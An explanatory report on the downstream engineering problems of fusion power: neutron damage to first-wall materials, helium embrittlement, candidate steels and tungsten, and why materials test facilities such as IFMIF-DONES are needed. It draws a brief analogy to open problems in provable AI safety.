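# Materials, tritium and maintenance in fusion power, and whether provable AI safety has similar later problems

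## What must a fusion power plant do besides confine a hot plasma?

A fusion power plant would make electricity from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join into heavier ones. No such plant exists yet. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they join in useful numbers only at around 100 million degrees Celsius, where the fuel is a plasma, a gas of free nuclei and electrons. Contact with a wall would cool the plasma and erode the wall, so many designs hold the plasma in a magnetic field, most often inside a doughnut-shaped chamber called a tokamak.

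News about fusion usually concerns energy gain, the ratio of the fusion energy a plasma releases to the energy used to heat it. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in southern France, has a target gain of at least 10. Gain depends on the plasma's temperature, its density and how long it keeps its heat. The physicist John Lawson worked out the relation in 1957. Whyte, Lo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants* that Lawson's criterion requires no detailed knowledge of the machine. That made it useful for comparing very different devices, but it also means that the usual measure of progress leaves out the wall around the plasma, the fuel supply and the time repairs take.

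### The reaction and its neutron

Most proposed plants would burn a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, because it reacts more readily than any other fuel. The reaction (D-T fusion from here on) is

D + T → helium-4 (3.5 MeV) + neutron (14.1 MeV)

An MeV is a million electronvolts, a unit used for the energy of single particles. The reaction releases 17.6 MeV in total, and the neutron carries 80% of it. The two products fly apart with equal and opposite momentum, and the helium nucleus is four times as heavy, so the neutron leaves with four times the energy.

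The helium nucleus has an electric charge, so the magnetic field bends its path into a tight spiral and keeps it in the plasma, where it passes its energy on to the fuel and helps to keep the reaction going. The neutron has no charge, so the field barely affects it, and it flies straight out of the plasma into the surrounding structure. Whyte and colleagues estimate that it travels about ten centimetres between collisions in a solid or liquid, so it deposits its energy deep inside the structure as well as near the surface.

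No improvement in the magnets will keep neutrons from reaching the structure, and a plant operator would not want it to, because the neutrons that damage the structure also carry most of the energy the plant sells. A laser-driven plant has the same difficulty, since D-T fuel gives off the same neutrons however it is compressed or confined.

### From the plasma outward

The first wall is the solid surface that faces the plasma, together with the structure directly behind it. It takes radiation and stray particles from the plasma on one side and has coolant on the other. *Blanket and Shield Design*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Wisconsin, gives its thickness as about a centimetre. Most neutrons go straight through it.

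The divertor is the exhaust plate, usually at the bottom of a tokamak, to which the magnetic field steers particles that leak from the edge of the plasma. It has to remove impurities, much of the plasma's heat, and the helium from the reaction, which would otherwise dilute the fuel. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) puts the steady heat load on such surfaces at 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre, even after operators have spread the heat as well as they can. The metal cladding around the fuel in an ordinary fission reactor handles about 1 megawatt per square metre, according to the UK Atomic Energy Authority lecture *Materials Science for the Fusion Industry* (Dickinson-Lomas, 2026).

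The breeding blanket, a layer of lithium-containing material roughly half a metre thick, sits behind the first wall. Neutrons heat the blanket as they collide with its atoms and slow down, and a coolant carries the heat to the turbines. Some neutrons react with the lithium to produce helium and tritium. The plant needs this tritium because almost none occurs naturally. Gehrig (2026) remarks in *Let's get cozy with some blankets!*, a lecture from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, that a D-T plant in effect runs on deuterium and lithium.

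In the Wisconsin notes, the blanket is surrounded by about 20 centimetres of reflector, which sends escaping neutrons back, and then 50 to 100 centimetres of shield to absorb the rest. The vacuum vessel keeps air out and radioactive material in. The magnets sit outside the vessel. Their coils are superconducting, which means they carry current without resistance, but only while very cold. Dickinson-Lomas shows the temperature falling from about 2,000 °C on the plasma side to −269 °C at the coils, across only a couple of metres. Neutrons that leak through the shield warm the coils and, over time, damage them.

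A fusion power plant poses three problems that have little to do with confining the plasma. Neutrons wear out the structure. The plant must make and recover its own tritium. The worn parts become radioactive, so machines rather than people have to replace them. The U.S. Department of Energy lists all three problems as open. Its roadmap tracks progress in six areas, only one of which is about confinement.

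### Shots and years

Experiments run in shots, pulses that last seconds or minutes with long pauses between them. A power plant has to run for months at a stretch, so it accumulates more damage.

Engineers measure damage to a metal in displacements per atom (dpa), the average number of times that collisions have knocked each atom out of its place. *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion Materials* (2014) assumes a rate of 15 dpa per year of full-power running in the first wall of a European demonstration plant. At that rate, a 500-second shot, which is long by today's standards, causes about 0.0002 dpa, or roughly one displacement for every four thousand atoms.

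Whyte and colleagues turn this into a formula that holds for any kind of fusion machine. All the fusion energy has to leave through some surface around the fuel, and that surface can pass only so much energy per square metre before the operator has to replace it. If the limit is X and the fusion power per square metre is P, then

running time before replacement = X / P

For D-T neutrons, they estimate about 10 dpa for each megawatt-year of neutron energy per square metre. A megawatt-year is the energy one megawatt delivers in a year. If the structure must be replaced at 25 dpa, X is 25 / (0.8 × 10), or about 3.1 megawatt-years per square metre, because neutrons carry 80% of the fusion energy. At 4 megawatts of fusion power per square metre, a value they use in their examples, the wall lasts a little over nine months. The estimate of 10 dpa is rough, perhaps accurate to within a factor of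 two. They also regard X as the most optimistic limit, because overheating or repeated heating and cooling could make the wall fail sooner.

A designer can make a plant's structure last longer by lowering the power. *Yinsen* (2026) describes a small tokamak for ships and remote sites that would produce only 0.7 megawatts per square metre, which would keep its structure below a limit of 35 dpa for twenty years. It could run at higher power for short periods, but this would use up the blanket and vessel faster.

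*Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (2026) describes an experiment at the other extreme, designed to fire 3,000 full-power D-T shots of ten seconds each, or a little over eight hours of burning in its whole life. Its designers worried about neutrons mainly because they heat the coils, which must stay below 33 kelvin during each shot to remain superconducting. If displacement damage were the only limit, the superconducting parts could last for more than ten times as many shots. The study describes SPARC, Commonwealth Fusion Systems' tokamak, as limited in the same way. A team could build and run either machine successfully and still learn little about how a wall ages.

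The same arithmetic applies to fuel. Each D-T reaction releases 2.82 × 10⁻¹² joules (Cismondi, *Blanket Basics*). A shot at 500 megawatts of fusion power for 500 seconds therefore burns a bit less than half a gram of tritium, an amount that an experiment's operators can bring in from outside. A year at the same power burns about 28 kilograms.

Radioactivity is a partial exception, because it becomes a nuisance early. Neutrons create radioactive atoms in the machine. The number of short-lived ones levels off, but the long-lived ones accumulate for as long as the machine runs. ITER's planners have to work around this even in the first phase of research, before any tritium enters the machine, because pure deuterium plasmas also give off some neutrons. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) schedules the end of deuterium operation about twelve months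 before people enter the vessel, so that the radioactivity can die down. It also uses ordinary hydrogen, which produces no such neutrons, for much of the riskiest early commissioning, so that workers can still go in and fix what breaks. Workers will not be able to do this in a plant that has burned D-T fuel for years.

### ITER's dose and a power plant's

ITER will be the largest source of evidence about burning plasmas, so it matters how much of a power plant's neutron exposure it will reach. Kemp's *Introduction to fusion power plant materials*, a set of University of Cambridge teaching pages, reproduces a 2002 comparison.

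| Condition at the first wall | ITER | Plant of the DEMO type |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron energy received (megawatt-years per m²) | 0.3 | 10 |
| Displacement damage (dpa) | 3 | 120 |
| Operating cycles | 30,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Replacement of components | none | every 5 years |

DEMO is the usual name for a demonstration power plant of the generation after ITER, and several countries have designs for one. The cycles and damage rows show the same contrast between ITER and a power plant. A plant would have fewer and longer burns than ITER, and the damage differs by a factor of forty.

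That factor describes a mature plant better than a first one. To take its ten megawatt-years per square metre in a single five-year cycle, a wall must receive two megawatts per square metre without a pause, which no first-of-a-kind plant is likely to manage. When European planners reassessed their DEMO in 2012, they assumed an availability (the fraction of calendar time in which the plant runs) of only 30%. They also planned to replace the first wall after 20 dpa, or about four years, according to *Reducing Risk and Accelerating Delivery of a Neutron Source for Fusion Materials*. A dose of 20 dpa is about seven times what ITER will receive in its lifetime. Estimates of the yearly damage rate also vary. *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials for a near-term DEMO* (2014) gives about 12 dpa per full-power year for the European design, while Dickinson-Lomas gives 20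 to 50 dpa a year for blanket structures in general.

Even the least demanding of these schedules is well beyond ITER's range. According to Dickinson-Lomas, several forms of damage, including swelling, begin only above about 10 dpa. ITER's wall will not reach that level in its lifetime.

Under the plan described by Yoon and colleagues, ITER will reach its best-known goal, a gain of 10 at 500 megawatts for 300 to 500 seconds, after producing about 1% of its lifetime neutrons. By the rule of 10 dpa per megawatt-year, the first wall will have taken about 0.03 dpa by then. Success would be a real result about plasmas but would provide almost no evidence about how well walls withstand neutron damage.

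ITER is still years from operating. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that six of the nine sections of its vessel were in place, with the last due in about a year. Becoulet, of the ITER Organization, says the target dates are 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for the first deuterium-tritium operation.

Other fuels would ease some of these problems. A plant that burned deuterium alone would not need to breed tritium, and neutrons would carry about 34% of its energy, compared with 80% for D-T. However, Whyte and colleagues estimate that a wall could pass only about 50% more fusion energy before replacement, assuming that operators remove the tritium and helium-3 that the reaction makes before they burn. The main reaction between ordinary hydrogen and boron releases no neutrons, although side reactions release a few. All these fuels are harder to burn than D-T,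 so using one would make the plasma problem worse.

### Downstream problems

Wall damage, tritium supply and remote repair are downstream problems in fusion, meaning that they stop a programme from reaching its goal only after it has solved its best-known problem. While no plasma could burn for long, a wall that would fail after nine months of burning delayed nobody. People may know of a downstream problem for decades and leave it for later.

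Provable AI safety may face a similar problem. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not cause certain kinds of harm, and the best-known obstacle has been the difficulty of finding such proofs. Even if they could find them, they might still lack something else they need, such as a correct description of the world in which the system acts or a correct definition of safety.

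## What do fusion neutrons do to the materials around the plasma?

A 14.1 MeV neutron that enters a steel wall passes many atoms before it hits a nucleus. Usually it bounces off and knocks the struck atom, called the primary knock-on atom, out of its place in the crystal. An iron nucleus is about 56 times as heavy as a neutron, so it picks up at most about 7% of the neutron's energy in one bounce, and usually much less. Zinkle (2012), in *Challenges in Developing Materials for Fusion Technology*, gives the average knock-on energy in iron as 50 keV (thousand electronvolts) for fusion neutrons and 10 keV for fission neutrons.

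It takes only some tens of electronvolts to permanently displace an atom from its site, so a 50 keV atom can displace hundreds of others. It strikes its neighbours, they strike theirs, and within about a picosecond (a millionth of a millionth of a second) this displacement cascade has disordered a small region of the crystal. Nearly all the atoms then drop back into a regular site, though often not their original one. The cascade leaves some vacancies, which are empty sites, and an equal number of interstitials, which are extra atoms squeezed between the regular sites.

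In a warm metal these defects move. A vacancy and an interstitial that meet cancel out. Others form clusters or end up at the boundaries between grains, the small crystals that make up the metal. Zinkle (2004), in *Fusion Materials Science*, estimates that at 100 dpa about 99.9% of the displacements must heal in this way for the structure to stay usable. In off-the-shelf alloys, typically 90 to 99% do.

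Zinkle concludes from simulations, microscopy and hardening tests that fusion and fission neutrons do equivalent damage for the same dpa, even though fusion neutrons have more energy. An energetic cascade splits into several smaller ones, each much like the cascade from a fission neutron. Some older experiments fit this conclusion less well. *Helium-Hydrogen Synergistic Effects in Structural Materials Under Fusion Neutron Irradiation* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) cites a comparison in which annealed copper needed a dose of fission neutrons 17 times as large as the dose of fusion neutrons to harden by the same amount. Such tests used low doses and mostly pure metals or simple alloys, so they are weak evidence about steel after years in a plant.

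### How engineers calculate dpa

Nobody can count the displaced atoms in a wall, so engineers calculate them. They start from the number of neutrons of each energy that reach a given spot. Libraries of nuclear data then tell them how often such neutrons produce knock-on atoms, and with what energies. The last step converts each knock-on energy into a number of displacements. The standard formula, which Norgett, Robinson and Torrens published in 1975, is

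displacements = 0.8 × E / (2 × E_d)

Here E is the part of the knock-on atom's energy that goes into collisions with other atoms (the rest goes to electrons), and E_d is the threshold energy for displacing one atom. The usual threshold for iron is 40 electronvolts, so 50,000 electronvolts of collision energy gives 500 displacements. Halving the threshold would double that number. In *Scoping of material response under DEMO neutron irradiation*, Gilbert and Sublet (2016) used 53 electronvolts for tungsten because they thought it more realistic than the standard value.

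The nuclear data can matter even more. Gilbert, Dudarev and colleagues (2013), in *Neutron-induced dpa, transmutations, gas production, and helium embrittlement of fusion materials*, calculated the damage to tungsten armour on the first wall of one DEMO design. They got about 4.5 dpa per full-power year with an older European data library, and about 14.5 with a newer one, TENDL-2011, using the same armour, neutrons and displacement formula. The change for iron was smaller. Gilbert and colleagues advise caution with dpa wherever few measurements support the data. The European materials assessment, *Developing Structural, High-heat flux and Plasma Facing Materials for a near-term DEMO*, used the newer figures and added a margin of 25%, which is much smaller than the threefold change for tungsten.

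Even a correct dpa value measures only exposure, so two pieces of steel with the same dpa can be in very different condition. The standard formula describes a metal near absolute zero, where defects stay where the cascade left them. According to Zinkle, fewer than 10% of the displacements counted by the formula survive at working temperatures. *Displacement damage study in tungsten and iron for fusion neutron irradiation* (Rajput, Subhash and Srinivasan, 2020) used simulated cascades to calibrate a corrected count that allows for early recombination. Neither count includes the wall's temperature, the damage rate, or the new elements the neutrons created.

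### Helium

Sometimes a neutron enters a nucleus instead of bouncing off, and the nucleus emits a proton or a helium nucleus and becomes a different element. The main source of helium in steel is iron-56, which turns into chromium when it emits a helium nucleus. Gilbert and colleagues put the minimum neutron energy for this reaction at about 3.7 MeV. Most fission neutrons have less energy than that, but a neutron straight from a D-T plasma has almost four times as much.

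The difference in output is large. Gilbert and Sublet calculate that iron in a DEMO first wall gains around 100 atomic parts per million (appm) of helium in a full-power year, meaning 100 helium atoms for every million atoms of metal. In the three fission reactors they compared it gains 1 appm or less. Zinkle gives typical maximum values for the structures inside different reactors, from which the helium per dpa follows:

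| | First-generation fission | Advanced fission | Fusion demonstration plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose (dpa) | 1 | 30–100 | 150 |
| Helium (appm) | 0.1 | 3–10 | 1,500 |
| Helium per dpa (appm) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

Later estimates for fusion are close to this. The European assessment uses 12 appm of helium per dpa for steel, and Huang and colleagues give 10 to 15, along with 40 to 50 appm of hydrogen. Hydrogen moves easily through hot metal and much of it may escape, although defects can trap it. The helium figure for iron is fairly secure, since Gilbert and Sublet calculated it with four data libraries and all the results fell within about 16% of the average. The data for tungsten are worse. *FENDL* (2023), which describes the reference data library for fusion, reports that two newer libraries give more than twice as much helium as an older one.

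Helium does so much harm because it does not dissolve in metal. It is a noble gas and forms no bonds with the atoms around it, so it fits only where there is already room. Gilbert and colleagues put the energy needed to insert a helium atom into otherwise perfect iron at 4.34 electronvolts, and into an existing vacancy at 2.77. At 500 °C the thermal energy of an atom is less than a tenth of an electronvolt. Helium atoms therefore diffuse through the crystal until they reach a vacancy, a cluster of defects or a grain boundary, where neighbouring crystals fit together badly and leave gaps. Bubbles form as more helium collects at these sites.

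A boundary full of helium is weak. Gilbert and colleagues estimated when it would break by setting the energy stored in the crowded helium equal to the energy needed to create two new surfaces:

helium atoms per area × energy per atom = 2 × surface energy per area

For iron with grains half a micrometre across, the limit is about 765 atomic parts per million, which a first wall would reach in about six full-power years. The earlier estimate was four years because it left out the gaps that grain boundaries already contain.

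Metal with larger grains has less grain boundary to hold the helium, so the limit falls in proportion. For five-micrometre grains it would be about 76 appm, which the wall would reach within a year. That figure is probably too low, because the model assumes that all the helium reaches a boundary, and in a large grain much of it would stick to defects on the way.

The problem is mostly confined to the parts nearest the plasma. In the same DEMO model, iron at the first wall contains about 400 appm of helium after three full-power years, while iron in the plate behind the blanket contains barely 1 appm.

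### How irradiated metal fails

Zinkle lists five kinds of damage, each with a temperature range and an approximate dose at which it begins. He gives temperatures as fractions of the metal's melting point in kelvin. The last column shows the corresponding temperatures for pure iron.

| Damage | Starts at (dpa) | Fraction of melting point | For iron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening and embrittlement | 0.1 | below 0.4 | below 450 °C |
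| Irradiation creep | 10 | below 0.45 | below 540 °C |
| Unwanted new phases | 10 | 0.3–0.6 | 270–810 °C |
| Void swelling | 10 | 0.3–0.6 | 270–810 °C |
| Helium embrittlement | 10 | above 0.5 | above 630 °C |

The first effect of neutron damage is hardening. A metal bends when dislocations, which are line-shaped faults in the crystal, slide through it. Neutrons create small clusters of defects that block the dislocations, so the metal becomes stronger but stretches less before it breaks. Once a few dislocations have cleared a path, later ones can follow it, and the strain concentrates there. The types of steel that fusion designers prefer also have a transition temperature below which they crack instead of bending, and hardening raises it. A wall that was tough while hot could then become brittle when the plant cools for maintenance.

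Creep is slow, permanent stretching under a steady load. All metals creep when hot enough, but irradiation also makes them creep at temperatures where they otherwise wouldn't. New phases can form because moving defects carry some alloying elements with them. Where these elements collect, they can form compounds that make the metal weaker or more brittle.

Swelling happens because dislocations absorb interstitials slightly more readily than vacancies. The leftover vacancies gather into voids, and the part grows. Swelling is worst at intermediate temperatures, because in cool metal most vacancies meet an interstitial before they can gather, and in very hot metal the voids lose vacancies as fast as they gain them. Helium makes it easier for voids to start because its pressure keeps small bubbles from collapsing. Once a bubble grows past a critical size, it keeps absorbing vacancies without more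 gas.

Adding more helium can sometimes reduce swelling, because the vacancies are shared among so many tiny bubbles that few bubbles reach the critical size. Huang and colleagues reproduce data for pure copper in which swelling peaks at about 10 appm of helium per dpa. Steel may not behave like copper, but that peak is uncomfortably close to the ratio in a fusion plant.

At higher temperatures, helium quickly reaches the grain boundaries and forms bubbles, which grow when the metal is under stress. The boundaries then open up, and the part breaks after stretching very little.

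### The usable range for steel

The European assessment rejected 316L(N), an ordinary stainless steel, because it loses much of its ductility at around 300 °C and 10 dpa, swells too much above 20 dpa at 400 to 500 °C, and suffers severe helium embrittlement above 550 °C at helium levels as low as 10 to 100 appm. European designers instead chose EUROFER, a steel with about 9% chromium and a different crystal structure, which swells very little under fission neutrons. EUROFER is a reduced-activation steel, meaning that its makers leave out elements that would stay radioactive for a long time.

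EUROFER still has a narrow working range, about 350 to 550 °C. The lower limit comes from embrittlement. Fission-reactor tests show that steel irradiated below roughly 325 to 350 °C can have a transition temperature of 0 °C or more, which the assessment considers too high for use. Helium produced by fusion neutrons may raise this limit, but nobody has measured by how much. The upper limit comes from creep. Above 500 to 550 °C, EUROFER under a typical design stress breaks in less than 10,000 hours (about 14 months), while the first blanket of the European DEMO would have to last at least 12,000 hours.

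This range makes it hard to choose a coolant. Water in the proposed blankets runs at 290 to 320 °C, which is too cold for the steel. Helium gas can run hotter, but the most efficient turbine cycles need about 650 °C, which is too hot. If EUROFER limits the gas to a maximum of 480 to 500 °C, the plant would miss its net electricity target, because the helium pumps alone use about 150 megawatts.

Operators might heat the steel to 550 °C from time to time to let the defects heal. Tests after fission irradiation suggest that this works, but nobody knows what happens after many cycles, or what the helium does during them. They might also adapt steels from coal-fired power stations. Some versions have lasted more than 30,000 hours at 650 °C under nearly the same stress. However, they had not been irradiated in a reactor, and no low-activation version existed when the assessment appeared in 2014.

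### Tungsten and silicon carbide

Tungsten is the leading candidate for the surfaces that face the plasma. It melts at about 3,420 °C, conducts heat well and erodes slowly. According to Gilbert and colleagues, neutrons at the first wall produce only about 4 appm of helium a year in tungsten, compared with 140 in iron.

Tungsten's main weakness is that it is brittle below a transition temperature, which ranges from room temperature to more than 500 °C depending on how the metal was made (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026, *Irradiation-Driven Recrystallization in Fusion-Grade Tungsten*). Manufacturers make it tougher by rolling it, which leaves it full of dislocations. At high temperature, new, undistorted grains replace the rolled structure and the tungsten becomes brittle again. This process, called recrystallisation, limits how hot the armour can run.

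Neutrons make it easier for tungsten to recrystallise, because the damage they leave stores energy that drives the growth of new grains. But they also turn some of the tungsten into rhenium, which collects at grain boundaries and slows their movement. In Yu and colleagues' computer model of both effects, irradiation alone lowered the recrystallisation temperature substantially, and rhenium brought it back to its original level or higher. This would help designers, but it is a prediction from a two-dimensional simulation, not a measurement in a fusion plant.

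Rhenium may also do harm, because it and osmium, another product of transmutation, can separate out as hard, brittle particles. Gilbert and colleagues calculate that first-wall armour would contain about 2% rhenium after three full-power years. Divertor armour, which receives fewer neutrons, would contain less than 1%.

Irradiated tungsten also conducts heat less well, because defects and foreign atoms scatter the electrons that carry most of the heat. The surface then gets hotter under the same heat load. In *Comparative analysis of tungsten armor and a liquid-lithium film as first walls*, Bozorov (2026) modelled a millimetre of tungsten in a laser-fusion chamber. Fresh armour stayed 378 °C below its melting point, but a loss of conductivity near the surface could heat it to that point.

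Designers would use silicon carbide, a ceramic, as fibres set in a matrix of the same material. Zinkle described it in 2004 as the least developed of the main structural candidates but the one with the greatest potential, because it stays strong at very high temperatures and becomes only weakly radioactive. The best composites had by then kept their bending strength up to 10 dpa.

The European assessment was less favorable and left silicon carbide for a second or third generation of plants. Silicon carbide in a blanket has to pass heat to the coolant, but the thermal conductivity of its most conductive forms falls by a factor of about 30 after only 0.1 dpa at 200 °C. At 800 °C it still falls by a factor of ten within 2 to 3 dpa. Neutrons also produce far more helium in silicon carbide than in steel, with more than 10,000 appm over five years at the first wall. The assessment put vanadium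 alloys in the same group, partly because they absorb a lot of tritium.

### Three ways to resist damage

Zinkle and Snead's *Designing Radiation Resistance in Materials for Fusion Energy* (2014) describes three strategies for making materials that can withstand neutrons. The first is to choose a crystal structure that inherently tolerates radiation. Iron with EUROFER's crystal structure has this advantage over copper, because its cascades do not directly produce large clusters of vacancies. The second is to choose a material in which vacancies cannot move at the working temperature, so they never gather into voids. The third is to fill the metal with tiny features that attract defects, so that vacancies and interstitials meet there and cancel out. Zinkle and Snead judged improved reduced-activation steels and silicon carbide to be robust options, a more favourable view of silicon carbide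 than the European one.

Most recent work on steel uses the third strategy. Oxide-strengthened steels contain particles a few nanometres across, up to 10²⁴ per cubic metre. The particles block dislocations, which makes the steel stronger when hot, and collect helium in many small bubbles away from the grain boundaries.

In an experiment Zinkle describes, Odette and colleagues placed EUROFER and an oxide-strengthened steel called MA957 in a fission reactor and injected helium into both, up to 25 dpa and 1,400 appm of helium at 500 °C. The EUROFER developed small bubbles and voids of about 5 nanometres, an early sign of serious swelling. MA957 had about ten times as many bubbles but no voids.

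These steels are hard to make. Producers mix metal and oxide powders, then press and roll them, and in 2014 they could make only kilogram batches of uneven quality. Ordinary welding does not work well on these steels. Zinkle also worries that the particles and bubbles that trap helium may trap some of the plant's tritium.

### The Michigan ion-beam test

Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed a family of steels that might avoid the manufacturing problem. Steelmakers can cast them by conventional methods, and heat treatment then produces the particles inside the solid metal. One of these steels, CNA9, contains titanium carbide particles. In a 2025 series of three papers, *MX precipitate behavior in an irradiated advanced Fe-9Cr steel*, Green, Graening and colleagues tested whether the particles would survive and whether they would hold helium.

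The team used ion beams at the University of Michigan because no neutron source could supply the right conditions. A beam of iron ions displaced atoms in the steel while a second beam added helium at 10 or 25 appm per dpa. Doses ranged from 1 to 100 dpa and temperatures from 300 to 600 °C. The team then located the particles and bubbles with electron microscopes.

At 15 dpa the particles trapped helium, provided that the steel was hot enough. Each particle held about five helium bubbles at 500 °C and nearly as many at 600 °C. At 400 °C the particles held almost none, probably because helium moved too slowly and the cascades were already wearing away the particles' surfaces.

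Green and colleagues found that by 50 dpa the particles had dissolved completely at both 300 and 500 °C under iron ions alone, and adding helium at 500 °C did not prevent this. Cascades knock atoms out of a particle and diffusion brings some of them back, but at high doses more atoms leave than return. The particles therefore stopped trapping helium somewhere between 15 and 50 dpa, and unpublished work that the team cites suggests about 25 dpa. The European DEMO's first blanket is meant to reach 20 dpa and its successor 50, so the particles might last through the first and would probably fail during the second.

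The steel did eventually swell, but the loss of the particles may not be the reason. In the university's own account, *A dual ion beam tests new steel under fusion energy-producing conditions*, DeLacey (2025) says the alloy swelled because it could no longer trap helium. But swelling at 500 °C was about 0.2% both at 15 dpa, when the particles were still there, and at 50 dpa, when they were gone. It reached about 2% only at 100 dpa. Green and colleagues think there were too few particles to matter much, because they provided only about 5% of the steel's capacity to absorb defects. CNA9 starts with about 2 × 10²¹ particles per cubic metre, several hundred times fewer than the best oxide-strengthened steels.

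Other carbide steels may do better. *Helium sequestration at nanoparticle-matrix interfaces in helium + heavy ion irradiated nanostructured ferritic alloys* (Parish and colleagues, 2017) reports irradiating an earlier member of the Oak Ridge family to about 50 dpa at 650 °C. About a third of the cavities were still attached to particles, although the particles were not all carbides of the same type.

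Green and colleagues judged swelling from only three doses, and their beams caused damage very quickly. At their rate, 100 dpa takes about 40 hours. A first wall that receives 15 dpa a year would take almost seven years at full power to reach the same dose, which gives defects and helium about 1,500 times as long to move between cascades.

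## Why has no wall material been tested in the neutrons it must withstand?

Green and colleagues used ion beams because no machine can yet give a piece of steel a power plant's dose of 14 MeV neutrons. A fusion power plant would produce such neutrons, but engineers need the test results to design one, and a regulator will want to see them before licensing it. ITER will not provide these results, because its first wall will take only about 3 dpa in its lifetime. World Nuclear News' *International agreement signed for fusion materials research facility* reports that nobody has ever tested materials at the level of irradiation that designers plan for demonstration plants.

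New structural materials take a long time to qualify even when they won't be exposed to neutrons. Zinkle (2009), in *Progress in Fusion Materials Research*, notes that the aerospace industry needs more than seven years to develop and qualify one, and that creep and fatigue tests take most of the qualification time. Reactor builders have to run the same tests on unirradiated metal, then irradiate more of the metal and test that too. UKAEA's *UK Fusion Materials Roadmap 2.0* (2025) concludes that fusion materials cannot follow the traditional qualification route because no facility fully reproduces the conditions inside a plant.

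Plasma physicists have had an easier time because each new machine brought them closer to the conditions they needed. Kurtz, Ghoniem and colleagues (2010) told a U.S. government advisory committee that materials researchers have to extrapolate much further from existing tests than plasma physicists do.

### Five substitutes

Most knowledge of irradiated steel comes from fission reactors. A sample can reach tens of dpa in a few years in a research reactor, and it can be large enough to stretch, bend and break afterwards. But at 20 dpa it contains only about 2 appm of helium, while the steel in a fusion wall would contain more than 200.

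Researchers can add some of the missing helium by doping the steel with boron or nickel. Boron-10 absorbs a slow neutron and splits into lithium and helium. Nickel-58 absorbs one neutron to become nickel-59, which emits a helium nucleus when it absorbs another. But the dopant also changes the steel. Boron tends to collect at grain boundaries, so the helium appears where it does the most harm, and the boron-10 is used up early, so most of the helium arrives before most of the displacement damage. Nickel spreads more evenly but can make steel harden more under irradiation. If a doped sample turns brittle, researchers can't easily tell whether the helium or the dopant caused it.

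Odette and colleagues injected helium into EUROFER and MA957 while keeping the nickel outside the steel. As Kurtz and colleagues show, a layer containing nickel lies against the sample, and neutrons make this layer emit helium nuclei into the surface. The helium goes only a few micrometres deep, which is enough to study how bubbles form under a microscope, but a standard strength test needs far more metal.

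Ion beams are by far the fastest way to reach a high dose, but they have the same limitation, because ions carry charge and stop within micrometres of the surface. Ions also do their damage far too fast, so Kurtz and colleagues conclude that they cannot simulate neutron damage. To measure the bulk strength of one material at one temperature, Kurtz and colleagues want at least half a litre of test space, with the neutron flux changing by less than 20% per centimetre.

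Spallation sources can irradiate larger samples. They fire high-energy protons at a heavy metal such as lead or mercury, and each struck nucleus throws off many neutrons. Some of these neutrons have far more than 14 MeV of energy. They make too much helium per displaced atom, often several times the fusion ratio, and more of some other elements than a fusion plant would produce.

Small D-T generators do produce neutrons of the right energy. The most powerful was RTNS-II, which ran at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California in the late 1970s and the 1980s. It fired deuterium nuclei at a spinning disc coated with titanium that held tritium, and it gave off about 3 × 10¹³ neutrons a second in all directions. At a distance r from such a source,

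neutrons per area per second = source strength / (4πr²)

This gives about 2.4 × 10¹² neutrons per square centimetre per second at one centimetre from the disc. A wall that receives one megawatt of neutron energy per square metre gets about 18 times as many. By the rule of 10 dpa per megawatt-year, a sample one centimetre away would have received about half a dpa in a year of continuous running, and a sample ten centimetres away a hundredth of that. Real experiments were much shorter. RTNS-II was useful for studying how damage begins, but not for studying the swelling and helium embrittlement that come later.

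These methods still help to rule out materials. Kurtz and colleagues would use them to choose the most promising ones to test in a fusion-like neutron source and to model how metals age.

### How IFMIF-DONES would work

IFMIF-DONES, a neutron source under construction at Escúzar, near Granada in Spain, will use a particle accelerator to produce a continuous beam of deuterons. A deuteron is a deuterium nucleus, made of one proton and one neutron loosely bound together. The beam will carry 5 megawatts, with each deuteron at 40 MeV and a current of 125 milliamps.

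The beam then hits a curtain of liquid lithium about 2.5 centimetres thick. When a deuteron passes close to a lithium nucleus, the nucleus can capture the proton while the neutron continues, mostly in the direction of the beam, in a process called stripping. The neutron keeps about half of the deuteron's energy. Because the deuterons slow down in the lithium, the neutrons have a broad range of energies centred on about 14 MeV. A few have more than 40 MeV, which is higher than any D-T neutron, but steel exposed to this mixture gains helium and displacement damage in nearly the same ratio as it would in a fusion reactor.

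The target has to be liquid because the beam puts its 5 megawatts into a patch of about 20 by 5 centimetres. That is 500 megawatts per square metre, at least 25 times the steady load on a divertor. The lithium flows at about 15 metres a second, so it crosses the beam in a few thousandths of a second and carries the heat away.

Metal samples will sit in heated capsules directly behind the curtain. The design targets are 20 to 30 dpa within two and a half years in about 0.3 litres, and 50 dpa within three years in the 0.1 litres closest to the beam. These targets equal roughly 8 to 17 dpa a year.

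Even the larger of these volumes is below the half-litre minimum given by Kurtz and colleagues. Researchers will therefore have to use steel specimens a few millimetres across and show that the results predict how full-sized parts will break. UKAEA lists this comparison as work still to be done.

IFMIF-DONES's dose rate is also modest. The European DEMO's wall would take about 4.5 dpa per calendar year at the plant's planned availability of 30%, and IFMIF-DONES could damage samples two to four times as fast. A mature plant that ran most of the time would damage its wall about as fast as IFMIF-DONES would damage most of its samples. Kurtz and colleagues wanted a source that could reach about 200 dpa, which would take IFMIF-DONES more than a decade even in its most intense spot.

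### From FMIT to IFMIF-DONES

In the 1970s, American engineers began designing the Fusion Materials Irradiation Test facility (FMIT) for the Hanford site in Washington State. It would have fired a 100-milliamp beam of 35 MeV deuterons at flowing lithium, much as IFMIF-DONES will. The U.S. government cancelled it in the 1980s, before it produced any neutrons for materials tests.

In the 1990s an international team adopted the same principle for the International Fusion Materials Irradiation Facility (IFMIF). It would have had two accelerators, each with a 125 milliamp beam, aimed at a single lithium target. Europe and Japan began detailed engineering work in 2007, but no one has built the full facility. IFMIF-DONES (DEMO-Oriented Neutron Source) is a smaller version with one beam.

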